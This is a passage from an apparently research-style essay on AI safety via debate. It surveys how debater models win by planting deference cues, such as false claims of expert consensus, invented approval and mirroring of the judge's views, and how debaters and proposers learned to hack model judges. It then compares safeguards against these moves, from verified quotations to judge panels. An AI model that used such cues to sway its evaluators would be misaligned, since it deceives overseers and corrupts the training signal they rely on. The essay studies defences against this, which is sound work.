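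If arguments must be self-contained, A has to leave out Wiles and find a reason. A good one is that 3987 and 4365 are both multiples of 3, so the left side is too, but 4472 is not, so no power of it can be. The judge can check this by adding up the digits of each number. The rule improves the debate here because A replaces a deference cue with an argument on the merits.

But A has refuted only one example, and the question is about all of them. Wiles's proof is more than 100 pages and uses mathematics that very few people can follow. If A cites it, a judge who follows Kenton and colleagues' rule must reject a correct answer. If A leaves it out, B can offer another near miss, and the judge has no general reason to believe every example will fail.

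With verified quotation, the judge would still defer to sources, but a program would confirm that the quoted words appear in them. A could quote a reference work that describes the proof, and B could no longer invent a paper refuting Wiles. But B could still quote a genuine news report from December 1993, when the first version of the proof had a known gap, and A would have to find a later source reporting that Wiles had repaired it.

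How much a ban on citations reduces the judge's accuracy depends on which debater would have made them. Suppose that in 100 debates the judge can't follow the proof and would have to guess without a citation. Only the honest debater cites a consensus in 60 of them, only the dishonest debater does in 20, and neither does in the other 20. A judge who always follows the citation gets 70 verdicts right on average, 60 by following the honest debater and 10 by guessing when there is no citation. If citations are banned, the judge guesses in all 100 debates and gets about 50 right, which is 20 fewer.

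If training teaches both debaters to always claim a consensus, the claims cancel out and banning them does no harm. A rule requiring verified quotations might preserve some of the 20 verdicts by making a false consensus harder to invent, although a dishonest debater can still quote real experts who are wrong. The ban is therefore better suited to subjects in which the judge can follow the arguments. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof would be better than either rule, since the judge would need to trust only the checking program and the translation of the question into formal language.

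### Hiding the judge's views and assigning sides

A debater that knows nothing about the judge can't tailor its answer to the judge's opinions. Carro and colleagues' models rarely abandoned their own view when the prompt didn't describe the judge, which suggests that withholding this information works, at least before training. It works less well when one model judges every debate in a training run, because the debater can learn the judge's leanings from its rewards.

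Debaters can also claim that the judge agrees with them without knowing the judge's views. One of Hwang and colleagues' stock lines was "Based on your past assessments, this method reflects reasoning you've consistently supported." The line contained no information about the judge, but it raised the average score of wrong solutions in 22 of 24 cases, by about 3.6% in those 22. It produced the largest increases of the seven techniques in the experiment.

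Hiding the judge's views also makes it harder for debaters to clear up the judge's doubts. Michael and colleagues instead had judges report after each round how likely they thought each answer was, and let the debaters see the figures and respond. When a question is ambiguous, the debaters may also need to know why the judge is asking and what the judge values. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters gather this information before they commit to an answer, but warn that a debater might use the conversation to steer the judge towards a misleading version of the question. Developers could instead tell both debaters the judge's purpose while hiding any opinion the judge has about the answer.

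Assigning sides at random stops a debater from choosing the side the judge favors, but the debater can still echo the judge's language. Suppose a judge distrusts health officials, and the debater has to argue that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. It could begin, "You were right to doubt the officials who told everyone to sew their own masks." If assigned the opposite side, it could say, "You were right to doubt the officials who say only their approved masks work." Either opening makes the judge's distrust seem to support the debater's side.

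Michael and colleagues assigned sides at random, but in 29% of the debates their judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. The judges began with almost no opinion about the answers, since the questions were about stories they hadn't read. Debaters would have more preconceptions to exploit on questions where judges already hold strong views, but the experiment did not test such questions.

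Random assignment requires a pair of rival answers, which many open-ended tasks don't have, and it rewards a model for defending falsehoods about half the time. Developers also lose any information that the model's own choice of answer would have given them.

### Length and timing

Length limits are meant to stop debaters from winning by writing more. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when those arguments were worse, so they rejected any speech shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Kenton and colleagues instead reduced a debater's reward for each extra word. Without a limit, their critic dominated the debates.

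However, none of the three moves needs many words. "Experts agree" takes two, while explaining why they agree might take 200, so a tight limit can make deference cues more attractive relative to arguments. Limits may also make good arguments harder to follow. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, nine found longer arguments easier to judge, and seven thought more than three rounds would be useful.

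Simultaneous final statements address a different problem, the advantage of speaking last, but on their own they could make false cues more effective. When the speaking order is random, a dishonest debater gets the last word only half the time. When final statements are simultaneous, it can always end with a false claim that nobody can answer. In the small one-cue model, this reduces the win rate of an honest debater who won't make such claims from about 55% to 38%.

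Simultaneous statements therefore also need a rule against new claims in the last round. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used a similar rule, which banned new evidence from the rebuttals. Michael and colleagues also suggest requiring an extra round whenever the judge changes sides. In 8% of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge switched sides and immediately ended the debate, so the opponent could not answer whatever had caused the switch.

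Simultaneous speeches still have to appear in some order on the page. Khan and colleagues had model judges decide each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. This doubles the number of judgments but prevents either side from benefiting consistently from its place in the order. Human judges would remember the first version, so a different person would have to read each one.

### Making false claims costly

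*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a 2020 experiment in which debaters won by using ambiguous language, which is hard to refute. The researchers proposed cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. If a debater says that specialists accept its answer, the opponent can ask the copy which specialists it means. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't reinterpret the claim to avoid them.

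Cross-examination could turn "experts agree" into a claim about particular people, which the opponent might be able to refute. It wouldn't help against an accurate report of a mistaken consensus. The method is hard to test with human debaters because people can't return to an earlier state of mind. The agenda lists an experiment on its benefits as future work.

Developers could also reduce a debater's reward when someone shows that its critique was spurious. If exposing a false cue during the debate affects only the verdict, exposure must be very reliable to deter the debater from using one. A separate penalty could work even if developers checked only a few debates afterwards. In the small model, a false cue raises the dishonest side's chance of winning by about 35 percentage points. If developers later catch one false cue in ten, a penalty of more than 3.5 times the reward for a win would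 outweigh this advantage on average.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly condemned 2% of honest critiques, a penalty of that size would lower an honest critic's average score by 0.07 wins per debate, which might teach it not to point out subtle errors. Auditors also need a way to find the truth, which is difficult for the questions debate is meant to address. Programs can easily detect invented quotations and citations, but it takes an expert to establish that a claim of consensus is false.

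No known experiment has tested a penalty for false critiques. In the closest one, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, possibly because the judge's votes were too noisy or the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. A penalty for false critiques might be easier to learn from, because it wouldn't depend on the judge's reaction.

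Michael and colleagues let their judges decide how to treat lies, and the judges usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious one. But honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and dishonest ones sometimes persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied. An automatic penalty for any apparent lie would have rewarded those false accusations.

### Instructions, checklists and training for judges

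The simplest safeguard is to tell the judge to resist manipulation. Kenton and colleagues' judge was told to be objective and "ignore persuasive language", but the lone proposer still persuaded it with authoritative language and invented approval. Hwang and colleagues' similar warning made an appeal to the judge's past assessments less effective, but did little against the claim that a model designed for logic would naturally agree with the solution.

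These failures may occur partly because a judge has to recognise a cue as persuasion before it can ignore it. A judge can mistake invented approval for part of the record, or a claim of consensus for evidence. The instruction also doesn't specify how much weight the judge should give a genuine expert opinion.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* recommends testing a checklist that makes judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. To target deference, the checklist could also make judges identify claims they accepted only because of who was said to hold them, and consider whether their verdict would change without those claims. Zhou's model judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first, which shows that a required step can help when the judge can solve the problem.

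According to the same paper, checklists have made different courtroom judges' decisions more alike. In debate, that may not be an improvement, because if all the judges share a tendency to trust experts, a checklist could make them agree more often on the wrong answer. Using a checklist also takes time, which matters when training needs many thousands of verdicts.

Some changes that seem likely to help a judge have made results worse. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once, hoping that a correct one would expose the flaws in a wrong one, but the proposer learned to hack this judge faster. They also made the proposer write short numbered steps that should have been easy to check, but the proposer's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the steps. Neither experiment included a critic, which might have made better use of the clearer layout.

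Training judges to recognise cues could help if the judges learned to discount those cues by the right amount. In the detective-story experiment, only 11% of participants identified the type of manipulation they had seen. Those participants chose the manipulated side less often than the others (46% against 60%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who are good at spotting manipulation may also simply be better judges.

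Khan and colleagues improved model judges by training them on debates, though not specifically on cues. GPT-3.5 Turbo became more accurate after training on 569 examples labelled only with the correct answer, but less accurate when trained to imitate human judges' reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points when its prompt included a few solved examples.

Hwang and colleagues leave open whether training can teach judges to detect persuasion and discount it. Training could make a judge too suspicious. Lukassen and colleagues found this problem in decision models, which rated good answers lower when they came with a citation. A judge that has learned to spot the cues debaters use now may also miss the ones they discover later.

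### Testing judges before training starts

A developer can run the cue-swap test on a judge before using it to train anything. The developer can start with Hwang and colleagues' materials, which include five wordings for each persuasion technique and hundreds of mathematics problems. Their main test added the wordings only to wrong solutions, so a test of a judge before training should also add them to right ones, to catch judges that distrust every citation.

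The test needs a lot of verdicts to find small effects. For a contest that is close to even, the margin of error around the cue effect is about

0.69 / √n

where n is the number of independent judgments of each version. Measuring the effect to within one percentage point takes about 4,800 judgments of each version, or 9,600 in total. A model can produce these cheaply. With human judges paid $4.50 each, as in the detective-story experiment, they would cost about $43,000.

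Small effects are worth finding because training can reward the same cue in every debate. But a planted-cue test covers only the cues the tester has thought of, and few would have thought to include a fake passage in which the critic approves the solution step by step. Developers could update the test during training by taking new phrases from winning speeches, moving them to the other side's speeches and asking the judge to vote again.

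This safeguard only detects a weakness. If a judge fails, the developer still has to replace the judge, change its instructions or keep the cue out of the debates.

### Stronger judges

A stronger judge can check more claims for itself, so it should have less reason to defer. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped stronger model judges more. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and models that reason before answering were harder to persuade. But both Hwang and colleagues and Brown and colleagues found cases where the more capable judge was easier to persuade.

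Some small judges are also hard to influence. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava's *SLMJURY* (2026), small model judges received the correct answer along with each solution. The best ones hardly changed their verdicts when the prompt told them to act as, for example, a strict or lenient judge. This may be partly because they had the correct answer, which debate judges don't have.

Having the same judge reason for longer isn't a reliable substitute. Laddha and colleagues found that eight of 13 judges were more accurate on mathematics when they gave one-word verdicts than when they reasoned at length first. On general questions, eight of the 13 were more accurate with long reasoning.

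Stronger judges also cost more, and the strongest available model may be the one in training. If a developer uses a copy of that model as the judge, the judge may share the debater's blind spots.

### The case for panels, and its limits

The theoretical argument for using several judges comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 90% on a panel of nine.

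A panel makes mirroring harder and also limits the damage from one judge's unusual weakness. If only one judge in nine has the weakness, winning that judge's vote will rarely decide the verdict.

The argument fails when judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To find out how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

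effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if φ is 1, they are worth one. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On another set of questions, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Better methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers. Human annotators were more independent, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

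Kohli's questions contained no debates, and results vary for panels that do judge debates. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six human verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the panels were correcting judges' mistakes or compensating for weak arguments by honest debaters. Repeated votes by one judge average out its random errors but not its consistent ones. Having GPT-4 Turbo judge each debate three times and taking the majority added about 4 points, but repeated votes slightly reduced accuracy in consultancy.

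Small panels of model judges may barely improve accuracy. Laddha and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three judges raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, and that letting the judges criticise one another's verdicts lowered it in every version they tried. Carro and colleagues found that discussion could lead panels of identical models to conform. AISI lists pooling, confidence weighting and discussion among human raters as open research questions.

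Judges are likely to share the error of deferring to experts, and a larger panel can make it worse. In the small model, when neither side uses a cue, a single judge picks the honest side 73% of the time, and the majority of nine judges voting independently picks it 93% of the time. When only the dishonest side uses a cue and every judge defers to the cue, a single judge picks the honest side 38% of the time, and the majority of nine picks it only 23% of the time. The judges' random errors are still independent, but each judge is now more likely to be wrong than right, so adding votes makes a wrong verdict more likely.

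Even a minority of deferential judges gives debaters a reason to use the cue. If three of the nine judges defer to it and the other six ignore it, the dishonest side's chance of winning the majority rises from about 7% to 22%. Planted-cue tests could help developers choose a better panel. Developers should look for judges whose weaknesses differ, because even judges from different companies offer little protection if the same cue fools them all.

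### The safeguards compared

The table lists what each safeguard can do against asserting consensus, claiming authority and mirroring. "Proposed" means that no known experiment has tested the safeguard for this purpose in debate.

| Safeguard | Moves it can block | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained arguments | Consensus and authority, when a debater cites them in place of a proof | Excludes real expertise the judge can't check | In use, but not tested separately |
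| Verified quotations | Invented authority and consensus | Some truths are hard to quote | Tested; raised a model judge's accuracy on stories |
| Hiding the judge's views | Mirroring, except blind claims of agreement | Debaters can't address the judge's doubts | Models rarely switched sides without a description of the judge |
| Assigned sides | Choosing the judge's side, but not echoing the judge's language | Rewards defending falsehoods; needs two answers | In wide use; blocks the choice by design |
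| Length limits | None directly | Cuts explanations short and favours brief cues | In use; helped keep the critic from taking over |
| Simultaneous final statements | None without a ban on new claims | Leaves last-minute claims unanswered | Format in use; effect on cues not tested |
| Cross-examination | Vague claims of consensus or authority | Longer debates; hard to test with people | Proposed |
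| Penalties for spurious critiques | False consensus and false authority | Needs audits; may punish honest critics | Proposed |
| Telling judges to ignore persuasion | All three in principle | Almost none | Tested; failed or helped only partly |
| Checklists | All three in principle | Slower verdicts | Proposed |
| Training judges to recognise cues | The cues covered in training | May make judges distrust honest citations | Proposed; general training on debates helped |
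| Planted-cue tests | None directly; they reveal weak judges | Many verdicts; misses unfamiliar cues | Method tested, but not as a check before training |
| Stronger judges | Consensus and authority, when the judge checks for itself | Expensive, and may not exist | Mixed results |
| Panels | Mirroring, and cues that sway few judges | More verdicts; magnifies shared errors | Large gains with people, small or none with most model panels |
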